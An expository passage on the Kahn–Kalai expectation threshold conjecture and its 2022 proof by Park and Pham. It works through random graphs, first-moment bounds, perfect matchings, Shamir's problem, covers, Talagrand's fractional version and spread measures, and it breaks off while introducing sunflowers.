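# The Kahn–Kalai expectation threshold conjecture and its proof by Park and Pham

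## Random structures, thresholds and first-moment counting

The Kahn–Kalai conjecture is a statement in combinatorics about the density at which a random structure acquires a given property. Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai proposed it in 2006, in *Thresholds and expectation thresholds*, and Jinyoung Park and Huy Tuan Pham proved it in 2022, in *A Proof of the Kahn-Kalai Conjecture*. A random network is almost certainly disconnected when it has few links and almost certainly connected when it has many. The threshold is the density in between at which the two outcomes are equally likely. Locating the threshold of a particular property can take mathematicians decades. It is much easier to calculate the expected number of copies of some pattern at a given density. Such averages give lower bounds on the threshold, and the theorem guarantees that the best of these bounds is too low by at most a logarithmic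 factor.

### Random graphs and random subsets

A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some pairs of them. The random graph G(n,p) has n vertices, and each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs is joined by an edge with probability p, independently of the others. Park (2023), in *Threshold phenomena for random discrete structures*, starts with the example of three vertices. There are eight possible graphs, all equally likely at p = 1/2, while at p = 0.01 the graph with no edges has probability about 0.97. The interesting cases have n large and p shrinking as n grows. At p = 1/n, for instance, a vertex has about one neighbour on average, however large the graph.

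The subject began with a slightly different model, in which Erdős and Rényi (1959, *On random graphs I*) picked a graph at random from all those with n vertices and exactly N edges. In *On the Evolution of Random Graphs* (1960), they described what such a graph typically looks like as N increases. They also mentioned the coin-flipping version, G(n,p), and judged it almost equivalent in most cases. Dividing N by the number of pairs of vertices gives the corresponding p. Most later work uses G(n,p), as do all the figures below.

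Erdős and Rényi were struck by how abruptly the typical graph changes as p increases. The best-known change happens near p = 1/n. If p is below 1/n by any fixed percentage, the largest connected component has at most on the order of log n vertices. If p is above 1/n by a fixed percentage, the largest component contains a constant fraction of the vertices.

The coin-flipping recipe works for any finite set X, not only for edges. Keeping each element independently with probability p gives a p-random subset of X. The random graph is the case in which X is the set of all pairs of vertices. A property is then a family F of subsets of X, and F is *increasing* if adding elements to a member always gives another member. Containing a triangle and being connected are increasing properties of graphs, but having an odd number of edges is not. Perkins (2024), in *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random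 structures*, gives an example from voting theory in which X is the electorate and the subset is the set of people who vote for a particular one of two candidates. "This candidate wins" is an increasing property under any sensible rule, since an extra vote should never make a candidate lose.

### Two definitions of a threshold

If an increasing property F holds for some sets but not all, the probability that a p-random subset has F is a polynomial in p that increases strictly from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. The threshold p_c(F) is the unique value of p at which this probability equals 1/2.

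A random graph on three vertices contains a triangle when all three edges are present, which has probability p³, so p_c is the cube root of 1/2, about 0.79. It is connected when at least two edges are present, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, so p_c is 1/2.

Erdős and Rényi's 1960 definition is older and looser. It applies to a sequence of properties, one for each n. In terms of p, a function p₀(n) is *a* threshold if the probability of the property tends to 0 whenever p/p₀ tends to 0, and tends to 1 whenever p/p₀ tends to infinity. Any constant multiple of a threshold is also a threshold, so this definition does not distinguish 1/n from 5/n.

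Bollobás and Thomason (1987), in *Threshold functions*, proved that every nontrivial increasing property has a threshold in this sense. Erdős and Rényi had already found threshold functions for many particular properties, but the general result was not obvious. For some properties, the probability might have risen from near 0 to near 1 only as p increased by a factor that itself grows with n.

Their proof relied on the Kruskal–Katona theorem, a result about the sizes of families of sets, but Perkins gives a modern argument in a few lines. The union of K independent p-random subsets contains each element with probability at most Kp. Because the property is increasing, the union has it whenever at least one of the K subsets does. So if a p-random subset has the property with probability ε, a Kp-random subset has it with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε)^K.

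At p_c the property holds with probability 1/2, so at ten times that density it holds with probability at least 1 − 2^(−10), or 99.9%. At a tenth of p_c the probability is at most 1 − 2^(−1/10), about 6.7%, since otherwise the union of ten independent copies would have the property more than half the time at a density no higher than p_c. Bollobás and Thomason obtained bounds of the same form for random subsets of a fixed size. By the same argument, p_c is itself a threshold in the Erdős–Rényi sense, so later authors can work with a single number instead of sequences.

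The Kahn–Kalai conjecture concerns the location of a threshold, which does not follow from the fact that one exists. Park and Pham set aside the width of the transition as a different line of research. A threshold is *sharp* if the range of p over which the probability rises from, say, 10% to 90% becomes negligible compared with p_c as n grows, and *coarse* otherwise. The threshold for containing a triangle is coarse. By the limiting formula that Perkins quotes, the probability rises from 10% to 90% as p increases from about 0.86/n to 2.40/n, nearly a factor of three, for every large n. The threshold for connectedness is sharp, and the same rise requires p to increase by a factor of about 1.5 when n is a thousand and about 1.16 when n is a billion. As a rule of thumb, a threshold is expected to be coarse when the presence of some small substructure essentially determines whether the property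 holds, and sharp otherwise.

### Counting what one expects to see

The standard way to show that p is too small for some pattern to appear is to compute the expected value of Z, the number of copies of the pattern in the random structure. This equals the number of places where a copy could sit times the probability that all the elements of one such copy are present, because expectations add whether or not the copies overlap.

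Markov's inequality bounds a probability in terms of this average. For any a > 0, the probability that a nonnegative quantity is at least a is at most its expected value divided by a. When the quantity is the count Z and a = 1, this holds because Z is at least 1 whenever a copy appears, so its expected value is at least the probability that one appears. If the expected number of copies is 0.01, the chance of seeing any is at most 1%. This is the *first-moment method*, "first moment" being another name for the expected value. It gives a lower bound on the threshold p_c. If the expected count at some p is at most 1/2, then the pattern appears with probability at most 1/2, so p is at most p_c.

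The first-moment method works especially well for triangles. There are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible triangles, each needing three edges, so the expected number is roughly (np)³/6. This tends to 0 if p is much smaller than 1/n and to infinity if p is much larger. For n = 1000, there are 166,167,000 possible triangles, and the expected number is 1/2 at p ≈ 0.00144. The threshold is therefore at least 0.00144, and the finer limiting formula gives about 0.0016.

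Triangles become likely in a random graph at far fewer edges than the number that guarantees one. At p = 0.0016, a random graph on 1,000 vertices is still very sparse, with about 800 edges expected. Turán proved, in a theorem that Erdős and Rényi cite for comparison, that a graph on 1,000 vertices can have 250,000 edges without containing a triangle.

The argument so far proves only half of the claim about triangles. A small expected count makes triangles unlikely, but a large one does not guarantee them. Park gives the example of a lottery that pays 10^1000 dollars with probability 10^(−100). The expected winnings are 10^900 dollars, but a ticket almost certainly wins nothing. Similarly, a random graph could in principle have a large expected number of triangles because it contains a huge number on rare occasions and almost always none.

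The second-moment method rules this out using the variance, which measures how widely the count is spread around its mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of seeing no copies is at most the variance divided by the square of the mean. The presence of one triangle affects the probability of another only if they share an edge, and few pairs do in a sparse graph, so the variance stays close to the mean. For n = 1000 and p = 0.01, the mean is 166 and the variance is about 215, so the probability of having no triangle is at most 215/166², which is under 1%. If pn tends to infinity as n grows, this bound tends to 0, and 1/n is a threshold for containing a triangle.

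### When one part is rarer than the whole

The threshold for a pattern is not always where its expected count passes 1. One counterexample consists of K4, which is four vertices with all six edges between them, and a seventh edge joining one of the four to a fifth vertex.

A K4 with one extra edge to a fifth vertex has five vertices and seven edges, so its expected count is of order n⁵p⁷, which passes 1 around p = n^(−5/7). The expected count of K4 alone is of order n⁴p⁶, which passes 1 only around the larger density p = n^(−2/3). Between these two densities, the expected number of copies of the whole pattern is large, but the random graph probably contains no K4 and therefore no copy of the whole pattern.

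The expected number of copies of a pattern can be well above 1 even when a random graph probably contains none. One example is a K4 with a tail, meaning an extra edge from one of its vertices to a vertex outside it. At n = 1000 and p = 0.012, the expected number of K4s is about 0.12, so the probability that the graph contains one is at most about 12%. Each K4 has 4 × 996 possible tails, of which 48 are present on average. The expected number of copies of the whole pattern is therefore nearly six, all contributed by the few graphs that contain a K4.

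Once p is well above n^(−2/3), K4s appear, and every vertex has so many neighbours that any K4 can be extended by a tail. So n^(−2/3) is also the threshold for the whole pattern. Park makes the same point with a slightly smaller graph, a K4 with one edge removed and a tail added, for which the naive guess is n^(−5/6) but the actual threshold is n^(−4/5).

The density of a pattern is its number of edges divided by its number of vertices. The K4 has density 6/4 = 1.5, and the tail lowers it to 7/5 = 1.4. In general, if m is the largest density among all subgraphs of a fixed pattern H, including H itself, then n^(−1/m) is a threshold for containing H. Erdős and Rényi proved this in 1960 for patterns with no part denser than the whole, and Béla Bollobás proved it for all fixed patterns in 1981. Kahn and Kalai restate the rule in terms of expected counts, which turned out to be important. In their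 form, the threshold is the least p at which *every* subgraph of H has an expected count of at least 1.

First-moment counting therefore still works for fixed patterns if one counts the right objects. The copies of K4 in this example form what was later called a cover, a collection of sets such that every structure with the property contains at least one of them. The skill is in choosing a cover with a small expected count.

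### Perfect matchings and the last few vertices

The rule for fixed patterns says nothing about patterns that grow along with the graph. The simplest of these is a perfect matching: a set of edges that pairs off all n vertices, so that each vertex belongs to exactly one edge of the set. (The number n has to be even.)

There are n!/(2^(n/2) (n/2)!) ways to pair off n vertices, which is close to √2·(n/e)^(n/2), where e ≈ 2.718. A perfect matching has n/2 edges, so the expected number of them in G(n,p) is about √2·(np/e)^(n/2). Because the exponent is large, this expected number rises sharply from near zero to very large as p passes e/n. For n = 1000, that is p ≈ 0.0027, where the graph has roughly 1,360 edges, compared with the 500 in a perfect matching.

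Yet at this density the graph has no perfect matching, and the reason is embarrassingly simple. Some vertices have no edges at all. The probability that a given vertex is isolated is (1 − p)^(n−1), so the expected number of isolated vertices is close to n·e^(−pn). At p = 0.0027 that is about 66 out of a thousand. The number falls to 1 only when p reaches (ln n)/n, with ln the natural logarithm, which for n = 1000 is about 0.007. These are the figures for a thousand vertices at several densities:

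| p | Expected perfect matchings | Expected isolated vertices | Chance that no vertex is isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3 × 10^(−67) | 135 | practically 0 |
| 0.003 | 4 × 10^21 | 50 | practically 0 |
| 0.005 | 3 × 10^132 | 6.7 | about 0.1% |
| 0.007 | 4 × 10^205 | 0.9 | about 41% |
| 0.010 | 10^283 | 0.04 | about 96% |

In the row for p = 0.005, the expected number of perfect matchings has 133 digits, but the probability that one exists is at most about one in 800.

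The remedy that worked for K4 with its tail does not help here, because no part of a perfect matching is scarce. Its parts are smaller matchings, and Park notes that all of their expected counts have reached 1 by the time p is of order 1/n. The obstacle is an isolated vertex, where none of the n − 1 possible edges is present.

This is the *coupon-collector effect*. Suppose each box of cereal contains one of n equally likely coupons, and one wants to collect them all. When j coupons are still missing, the next new one takes n/j boxes on average. Adding these waits gives n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), roughly n ln n. For 1,000 coupons the total is about 7,500 boxes, of which the first 500 coupons take 693 and the last coupon takes 1,000. In the random graph the vertices are the coupons, and each new edge collects two. Reaching every vertex therefore takes about (n ln n)/2 edges, or some 3,450 when n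 is 1,000. Dividing by the number of pairs gives p ≈ (ln n)/n. This exceeds e/n by a factor of 2.5 for 1,000 vertices and 5 for a million. The factor grows without bound, so 1/n is not the threshold even in the loose Erdős–Rényi sense.

Isolated vertices show that the threshold is at least of order (ln n)/n. To show that it is no higher, one must rule out every other obstacle. In 1947 W. T. Tutte characterised the obstacles completely by proving that a graph has no perfect matching exactly when one can delete some number r of vertices and leave more than r connected pieces of odd size. In *On the Existence of a Factor of Degree One of a Connected Random Graph* (1966), Erdős and Rényi went through these possibilities in an eight-step argument and showed that, once p is large enough to remove the isolated vertices, the probability that any other obstacle occurs tends to 0. A more precise result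 is that, if one adds random edges one at a time, then with probability tending to 1 the edge that reaches the last isolated vertex also completes the first perfect matching.

Other large patterns seemed to behave the same way, though the proofs came slowly. A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed tour that visits every vertex once. The expected number of such cycles again suggests a threshold of order 1/n, but every vertex needs two edges, and the coupon-collector effect again raises the threshold to order (ln n)/n. Finding this threshold was one of the main open questions of the 1960s, and Pósa found it in 1976.

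The threshold for a triangle factor, which splits all the vertices into disjoint triangles, was still unknown thirty years later. A vertex that lies in no triangle rules out a triangle factor, and this natural obstacle suggested a threshold of n^(−2/3)(ln n)^(1/3). The lower bound, as with perfect matchings, can be proved in a few lines. When Kahn and Kalai wrote their note, the best published upper bound was n^(−2/3+1/18), nearly a factor of n^(1/18) above the suspected threshold, although Anders Johansson had announced an upper bound of n^(−2/3+o(1)).

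## The two conjectures of Kahn and Kalai, 2006

### Shamir's problem

Triangle factors were one of several hard problems that Kahn and Kalai had in mind. Another was Shamir's problem, which concerns hypergraphs, where an edge may join more than two vertices. In an *r-uniform hypergraph* every edge is a set of exactly r vertices, so an ordinary graph is the case r = 2. A perfect matching is defined as for graphs, but has n/r edges, so n must be a multiple of r. For r = 3, finding one is like splitting a crowd into teams of three when only certain trios are willing to work together. Shamir's problem is to determine how large p must be to make a perfect matching likely, if each possible edge is present independently with probability p.

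Erdős heard the question from Eli Shamir in 1979. Kahn recalls in *Asymptotics for Shamir's Problem* (2019) that Erdős thought one could usually guess the answer to such problems almost at once, but wrote of this one, "Here we have no idea". Schmidt and Shamir, who obtained the first results, offered no guess either. In hindsight there is a natural guess, because isolated vertices are an obstacle here too. The last one typically disappears when each vertex lies in about ln n edges on average, which happens when p is of order n^(−r+1) log n. Cooper, Frieze, Molloy and Reed proposed this as the threshold in 1996.

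When the edges are random triples on 999,999 vertices, a perfect matching uses 333,333 edges. The expected number of perfect matchings passes 1 at about 2.5 million edges, but isolated vertices remain until there are about 4.6 million.

As with graphs, the lower bound is easy to prove but the upper bound is hard. For graphs, Erdős and Rényi could use Tutte's complete description of what prevents a perfect matching. Nobody has a comparable description for triples, and deciding whether a collection of triples contains a perfect matching is NP-complete. When Kahn and Kalai wrote their note, the best published upper bound for triples, due to J. H. Kim, was of order n^(−2+1/9), while the suspected threshold was n^(−2) log n.

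Johansson, Kahn and Vu (2008), in *Factors in random graphs*, proved that the threshold for a perfect matching in a random r-uniform hypergraph is of order n^(−r+1) log n for every fixed r. They used the same method to show that the threshold for a triangle factor in a random graph is of order n^(−2/3)(log n)^(1/3), as expected.

Their argument starts with all possible edges present, when the number of perfect matchings is known exactly, and deletes edges one at a time in random order. Each deletion destroys the surviving matchings that contain the deleted edge. Every matching uses n/r edges, so when m edges remain, the next deletion destroys on average a fraction (n/r)/m of the surviving matchings, regardless of which edges were deleted before. If the actual losses stayed close to these averages, the number of surviving matchings would stay close to its expected value and could not reach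 zero too soon.

The danger is that a few edges could come to belong to a large share of the surviving matchings, so that deleting one would destroy most of them. Most of the work in Johansson and colleagues' paper is to show that this is very unlikely as long as the count has kept up with its expected value so far. A standard inequality for sums of random steps with average zero then bounds the accumulated error. The method also shows that the number of perfect matchings is within a factor of e^(O(n)) of the average, a small error for a quantity of this size.

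Kahn returned to the problem a decade later and determined the constant, showing that the threshold is asymptotically (n/r) ln n edges. *Hitting times for Shamir's Problem* (2020) completes the proof of the sharpest statement, that when random edges are added one at a time, the edge that covers the last isolated vertex almost always also completes a perfect matching. Kahn had earlier considered that statement "probably hopeless".

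A third problem was Kahn's suggestion, in the 1990s, that a random graph contains any given tree on all n vertices once p is of order (log n)/n, provided that no vertex of the tree has more than a fixed number of neighbours. Richard Montgomery eventually proved this, again with a long argument. Frankston, Kahn and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholds versus fractional expectation-thresholds*, describe the hypergraph and tree proofs as "utterly unrelated". In each case, though, the threshold was a simple expected-count bound multiplied by at most a logarithm, and Kahn and Kalai conjectured that this is always so.

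### Covers and their cost

Each choice of what to count gives a first-moment lower bound on the threshold. The main conjecture concerns the best of these bounds.

A *cover* of an increasing property F is a collection of subsets of X such that every member of F contains at least one of them. The sets in a cover need not have the property. For example, the property of containing a perfect matching is covered by the perfect matchings, and also by the n − 1 possible edges at any one vertex, each taken as a one-element set, since every perfect matching uses one of those edges.

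The *cost* of a cover at p is the sum of p^|S| over its sets S, where |S| is the number of elements of S. A p-random subset contains S with probability p^|S|, so the cost is the expected number of the cover's sets that it contains. For example, the cover whose sets are the n − 1 single edges at one vertex has cost (n − 1)p. The *expectation threshold* q(F) is the largest p at which some cover of F has cost at most 1/2.

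The proof that q(F) is never above the threshold takes two lines:

1. Let p = q(F) and take a cover that costs at most 1/2. A p-random subset with the property contains some set of the cover, so by Markov's inequality the property has probability at most 1/2.
2. That probability increases with p and equals 1/2 at p_c(F), so q(F) ≤ p_c(F).

Connectedness on three vertices, which takes at least two of the three possible edges, is a case where q can be calculated by hand. The three pairs of edges form a cover, and the expected number of these pairs in the random graph is 3p², which equals 1/2 at p ≈ 0.41. Two single edges also form a cover, since any connected graph has at least one of them. Their expected number is 2p, which equals 1/2 at p = 0.25. For the cover made of one single edge and the pair formed by the other two, the expected number is p + p², which equals 1/2 at p ≈ 0.37. No other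 cover reaches 1/2 at a larger p than the three pairs do, so q is about 0.41, while the threshold is 0.5.

Checking every cover soon becomes impossible. Five vertices have ten possible edges, so there are 1,024 graphs and 2^1024 collections of graphs. Any single cover gives a lower bound on q(F), but proving an upper bound requires showing that no cover gives a larger value.

### One constant for every property

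The last ingredient is ℓ(F), which measures how large the structures in question are. A *minimal member* of F is a set that has the property but loses it if any element is removed. For connectedness, the minimal members are the spanning trees, which have n − 1 edges. Then ℓ(F) is the size of the largest minimal member, or 2 if that size is smaller than 2. (Without this exception the logarithm of ℓ(F) could be zero.) In the form that Park and Pham proved, the main conjecture states that there is a constant K such that, for every finite set X and every increasing property F that holds for some subsets of X but not all,

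p_c(F) ≤ K · q(F) · log ℓ(F).

The conjecture requires a single K that works for every property F, including properties of graphs of any size, properties of hypergraphs, and properties with no symmetry or recognisable structure. If K could depend on F, the statement would be trivial, because the ratio of p_c(F) to q(F) is finite for each F. The base of the logarithm does not matter, since changing it only changes K.

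Kahn and Kalai's original conjecture used a factor of log |X|, which the later version replaces with log ℓ(F). Michel Talagrand suggested the smaller quantity in 2010, for a related conjecture. For perfect matchings in a graph with 1,000 vertices, the change halves the logarithm, since ln |X| is about 13.1 and ln ℓ(F) is about 6.2. The change matters more for a triangle, where ℓ(F) is 3 for every n. The later version therefore locates the threshold to within a constant factor, while the original leaves a gap that grows with n.

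The table compares the bound with the true threshold for the problems above, ignoring constant factors. The spanning tree has bounded maximum degree, and r is fixed for the hypergraph.

| The random structure contains | ℓ(F) | q(F) | Bound from the conjecture | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a triangle | 3 | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |
| a perfect matching | n/2 | 1/n | (log n)/n | (log n)/n |
| a given spanning tree | n − 1 | 1/n | (log n)/n | (log n)/n |
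| a perfect matching of r-sets | n/r | n^(−r+1) | n^(−r+1) log n | n^(−r+1) log n |
| a triangle factor | n | n^(−2/3) | n^(−2/3) log n | n^(−2/3)(log n)^(1/3) |

Triangle factors are the only case here in which the conjectured bound is larger than the true threshold. A vertex lies in about n²p³/2 triangles on average, and this average has to reach about ln n before every vertex lies in at least one. Since the average grows as p³, p only has to grow by a factor of the cube root of ln n. Kahn and Kalai called their conjecture "a little off" in this case, though it would still have greatly improved on anything proved by 2006.

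### The second conjecture

Kahn and Kalai's second conjecture applies only to graphs and was their starting point. It extends the rule that the threshold for a fixed graph is the least p at which the expected number of copies of each of its subgraphs is at least 1. The same calculation can be done for a graph H that grows with n.

The *graphic expectation threshold* p_E(H) is the smallest p at which every subgraph of H with at least one edge has an expected count of at least 1/2 in G(n,p). Kahn and Kalai used 1 instead of 1/2. *On the Second Kahn-Kalai Conjecture* (Mossel, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2022) uses 1/2, so that p_E(H) is at most the threshold p_c(H) by Markov's inequality alone. The change lowers p_E(H) by at most a factor of two, which the constant K can absorb.

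If a complete graph on n vertices contains N copies of a subgraph with e edges, the expected count of that subgraph is N·p^e, which reaches 1/2 at p = (1/(2N))^(1/e). p_E(H) is the largest of these values over all subgraphs of H. The K4 with a tail has seven edges, so there are at most 127 subgraphs to check, however large n is.

The second conjecture states that there is a constant K such that, for every graph H,

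p_c(H) ≤ K · p_E(H) · log |V(H)|,

where |V(H)| is the number of vertices of H. Here H has as many vertices as the random graph, if necessary after adding isolated ones.

For graphs, the second conjecture is the stronger of the two. The copies of any one subgraph of H form a cover of the property "contains a copy of H", and their expected number gives a lower bound on the threshold. The best lower bound from covers of this kind is p_E(H), so p_E(H) is at most q(F). A general cover can mix sets of different shapes and single out particular vertices, as the cover by the edges at one vertex does. Park notes that the proof of the main conjecture makes crucial use of this freedom. Under the second conjecture, covers by copies of a single subgraph are enough to determine the threshold for containing H, at least up to the logarithmic factor.

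Kahn and Kalai also asked whether q(F) is always at most a constant times p_E(H). If so, the main conjecture implies the second up to the form of the logarithm. In a 2023 survey, Park lists that question as unanswered and calls the second conjecture "still wide open" after the proof of the main one.

The term "expectation threshold" has been used for two different quantities. Kahn and Kalai used it for p_E(H) and left q(F) unnamed. *Large-scale structures in random graphs* (2017) follows their usage. Frankston and colleagues gave the name to q(F) instead, noting that the original paper had used it slightly differently, and Park and Pham did the same. This report uses the newer terminology, in which the 2022 theorem concerns the expectation threshold q(F) and the second conjecture concerns the graphic expectation threshold p_E(H).

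### Why the logarithm has to be there

Perfect matchings show that some logarithmic factor is unavoidable, but different matchings share edges in complicated ways. One can compute everything in a simpler example.

Take 100,000 points, divided into 1,000 disjoint blocks of 100. Let F be the family of sets that contain at least one point from each block. A minimal member has exactly one point from each block, so ℓ(F) = 1,000.

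Every member of F contains at least one of the 100 points in any given block, so those points, taken as single-element sets, form a cover. The sum of p^|S| over the sets S in this cover is 100p, which is 1/2 at p = 0.005, so q(F) is at least 0.005. A much larger cover gives a better lower bound. It consists of the 100^1000 sets formed by choosing one point from each block, and its sum is (100p)^1000. Because the exponent is large, this sum stays below 1/2 until p is about 0.00999.

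To bound q(F) from above, choose one point uniformly at random from each block, independently, and call the resulting set T. For any set S of k points, the probability that T contains S is 0.01^k if the points lie in different blocks, and zero otherwise. Since T hits every block, it always contains at least one set of any given cover, so these probabilities, added over the sets in the cover, must total at least 1. The sum of 0.01^|S| over the sets S in any cover is therefore at least 1, so q(F) is below 0.01.

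A p-random subset misses a given block with probability (1 − p)^100, and the blocks are independent, so it hits all of them with probability (1 − (1 − p)^100)^1000. The true threshold is the p at which this equals 1/2, which is about 0.070. This is about seven times q(F), a factor close to the natural logarithm of ℓ(F), which is 6.9.

At p = 0.02, the random subset contains about 2,000 points, twice the minimum needed to hit every block. The expected number of ways to pick one point of the subset from each block is 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. Yet the subset misses about 133 blocks on average, and the probability that it hits them all is about 2 × 10^(−62). Like isolated vertices, the missed blocks are a coupon-collector effect. No expected count of sets inside the random subset reveals this effect, because it comes from blocks that contain no points of the subset.

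The gap widens with more blocks. For a million blocks of 1,000 points each, the threshold is about 14 times q(F), and ln ℓ(F) is 13.8. The ratio is close to the natural logarithm of the number of blocks when the blocks are large compared with that logarithm. The conjecture would therefore be false with any factor that grows more slowly than log ℓ(F).

Kahn and Kalai used a version with much smaller blocks, of roughly log |X| points each. The threshold then stays bounded away from 0 and 1 while q(F) is at most of order 1/log |X|, so the factor in their original statement cannot be replaced by a smaller function of |X| alone. They admitted that several of their conjectures had little support beyond a hunch that no property behaves much worse than this one.

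### What a counterexample would have needed

Kahn and Kalai wrote of their main conjecture, "It would probably be more sensible to conjecture that it is *not* true." They added that it did not seem easy to disprove and that a counterexample would be interesting in itself. According to Quanta Magazine's *Elegant Six-Page Proof Reveals the Emergence of Random Structure*, they looked for a counterexample rather than a proof. David Conlon, a mathematician at the California Institute of Technology, told the magazine that the conjecture had "seemed completely crazy".

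Kahn and Kalai doubted the conjecture because it would imply so much. A proof would settle both Shamir's problem and the tree problem, although the known approaches to them had little in common, and would also answer questions that nobody had yet asked. It would show that every increasing property, however contrived, has a low-weight cover at a density within a logarithmic factor of its threshold. They saw no general way to find that cover.

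A counterexample to the conjecture would have been a sequence of properties for which p_c(F) divided by q(F) log ℓ(F) grows without bound. A single property would not have been enough, since some K works for any one property. Far along the sequence, a random subset would usually lack the property even at densities well above q(F) log ℓ(F). The cause would have to be an obstacle that no cover accounts for and that raises the threshold by more than a coupon-collector effect does.

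An obvious way to try to build one is to nest the block example inside itself, so that the coupon-collector effect occurs twice. Each of the 100,000 points becomes a cell, which is a fresh copy of the 100,000-point example. A cell is complete if the random subset hits all 1,000 of its blocks, and the new property requires every outer block to contain at least one complete cell. Its minimal members have a million points, so log ℓ(F) doubles, and a large enough gap would start to look like a threat to the conjecture.

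Instead, the gap shrinks. Each outer block has 100 chances to contain a complete cell, so each cell needs to be complete with probability only 0.070, compared with 1/2 in the original example. This happens at p ≈ 0.058. The argument with a random minimal member still shows that q(F) is below 0.01, and the selections within one outer block form a cover that shows it is at least about 0.00995. The ratio has therefore fallen from seven to a little under six, while the conjecture allows a ratio twice as large as before.

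Kahn and Kalai sketched a possible route to a proof. A known inequality limits how slowly the probability of an increasing property can grow with p. Growth is slowest for properties of the form "contains this particular set", which that set alone covers. They proposed that any increasing property growing comparably slowly at some p, in a sense they made precise, should have a cover whose sets S satisfy Σ p^|S| ≤ 1/2 at that p. They also suggested that every increasing property might grow this slowly at some p no more than a logarithmic factor below its threshold. Together, the two statements would imply the main conjecture, but Park and Pham's proof uses neither.

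## The fractional version: Talagrand's proposal of 2010 and its proof in 2019

The main conjecture starts from the fact that F has no low-weight cover, and it is hard to build a proof on the absence of something. In 2010 the French mathematician Michel Talagrand proposed a weaker conjecture that is easier to work with. In his version, if no low-weight cover exists, then there is a way to pick a random member of F so that no small group of elements is especially likely to be in it, and a proof can use that random member.

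### Covers with weights

In *Are many small sets explicitly small?* (2010), Talagrand asked when a family of low probability has an explicit reason for being improbable. A cover is such a reason if the expected number of its sets contained in the random set is small, since this number is easy to compute and bounds the family's probability by Markov's inequality. Talagrand offers a prize for one version of the question in *Make 1000 USD from simple combinatorics*. For thresholds, he suggested assigning weights to the sets in a cover.

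A *weighted cover* of F assigns a weight g(S) ≥ 0 to every subset S of X so that, for each member of F, the weights of its subsets add up to at least 1. The family F is *weakly p-small* if some weighted cover makes the sum of g(S)·p^|S| over all S at most 1/2. The *fractional expectation threshold* q_f(F) is the largest p for which F is weakly p-small.

An ordinary cover is a weighted cover whose weights are all 0 or 1, so q(F) ≤ q_f(F). The proof that q_f(F) ≤ p_c(F) is the same as for q(F), except that we apply Markov's inequality to the total weight of the sets inside a p-random subset instead of their number.

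A committee of five shows that weights can help. Let F consist of the groups of at least three members, so that p_c is 1/2 by symmetry. Give each of the ten pairs a weight of 1/3. Any three people form three pairs, so the weights inside a majority add up to at least 1. If each member is chosen independently with probability p, the expected total weight of the pairs chosen is (10/3)p², which reaches 1/2 at q_f ≈ 0.387. The best ordinary cover consists of two disjoint pairs and the four triples that contain neither pair. The expected number of these sets chosen is 2p² + 4p³, which reaches 1/2 at q ≈ 0.377.

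Talagrand conjectured that p_c(F) ≤ K·q_f(F)·log |X| for some universal constant K. He then conjectured the stronger bound with log ℓ(F) in place of log |X|. Both conjectures are weaker than the corresponding forms of the Kahn–Kalai conjecture because q_f(F) ≥ q(F).

### From no cheap cover to a spread measure

Finding the cheapest weighted cover at a given p is a linear program, which means minimising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities:

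minimise Σ g(S)·p^|S|, subject to Σ_{S⊆T} g(S) ≥ 1 for every minimal member T, with all g(S) ≥ 0.

The inequalities for larger members then hold automatically. Every linear program has a *dual*, with one unknown for each inequality of the original and one inequality for each unknown. In this case the dual puts a mass ν(T) on each minimal member T:

maximise Σ ν(T), subject to Σ_{T⊇S} ν(T) ≤ p^|S| for every set S, with all ν(T) ≥ 0.

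By the duality theorem of linear programming, the minimum and the maximum are equal. Suppose that for every weighted cover, the weights of the sets S, each multiplied by p^|S|, sum to at least 1/2. Then some masses satisfy the dual inequalities and total at least 1/2. Dividing them by their total gives a probability distribution on the minimal members, under which a random T contains a given set S with probability at most 2p^|S|, which is at most (2p)^|S| when S is nonempty.

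A probability distribution on sets is *a-spread* if, for every S, a random set drawn from it contains S with probability at most a^|S|. At p = q_f(F), the minimum of Σ_S g(S)p^|S| over weighted covers g of F is exactly 1/2, so there is a 2q_f(F)-spread distribution on the minimal members of F.

Three people chosen at random from the committee include a given person with probability 3/5, a given pair with probability 3/10 and a given triple with probability 1/10. The smallest q for which these numbers are at most 2q, 2q² and 2q³ respectively is the square root of 0.15, or about 0.387. This is the value of q_f that the weighted pairs gave.

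Conversely, suppose T is drawn from an a-spread measure on F. The weights that any weighted cover g assigns to subsets of T always add up to at least 1, and their average total is at most Σ g(S)·a^|S|. This sum is therefore at least 1 for every weighted cover, so q_f(F) is below a. The argument about the 1,000 blocks in the previous section was an instance of this, since a random selection of one point per block is 0.01-spread. Up to a factor of two, then, q_f(F) is the smallest a for which F carries an a-spread measure.

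Kelly (2026), in *Thresholds for designs via spreadness and refined absorption*, suggests looking at the two extreme sizes of S. If S is a single element, the condition prevents any element from appearing too often. If S is a whole member with ℓ elements, the condition forces the family to have at least a^(−ℓ) members. For sizes in between, it limits how positively correlated the appearances of different elements can be.

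Frankston and colleagues call the spread measure "a usable starting point". With it, Talagrand's conjecture becomes the statement that if a family of sets, each with at most ℓ elements, carries an a-spread measure, then a random set of density K·a·log ℓ very probably contains one of them. The second-moment method proves this with ℓ instead of log ℓ, which is useless for perfect matchings because the required density exceeds 1.

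### Sunflowers

The method for getting from ℓ down to log ℓ came from a different problem. A *k-sunflower* is a collection of k sets in which every two have the same intersection, called the kernel. What remains of each set is a petal. The kernel may be empty, so k disjoint sets also form a sunflower. In 1960 Erdős and Richard Rado asked how many sets of size w a family can have if it contains no k-sunflower.

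They proved that more than w!·(k − 1)^w sets are enough to guarantee a sunflower of k sets. Their proof starts by picking as many disjoint sets from the family as possible. If there are k of them, they are a sunflower. If there are fewer, they have at most (k − 1)w elements in total, and every set in the family contains at least one of those elements. Some element therefore lies in at least a fraction 1/((k − 1)w) of the sets. We then keep only the sets that contain it, remove it from them, and repeat the argument with sets of size w − 1.

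In the other direction, choosing one point from each of w disjoint blocks of k − 1 points, in every possible way, gives (k − 1)^w sets with no k-sunflower. In a k-sunflower, the k sets would have to use either the same point or k different points from each block. No block has k points, so the k sets would all be the same. For k = 3 and w = 10, this gives 1,024 sets, while the upper bound is 3.7 billion. Erdős and Rado conjectured that the correct bound is c^w for some constant c that depends only on k.

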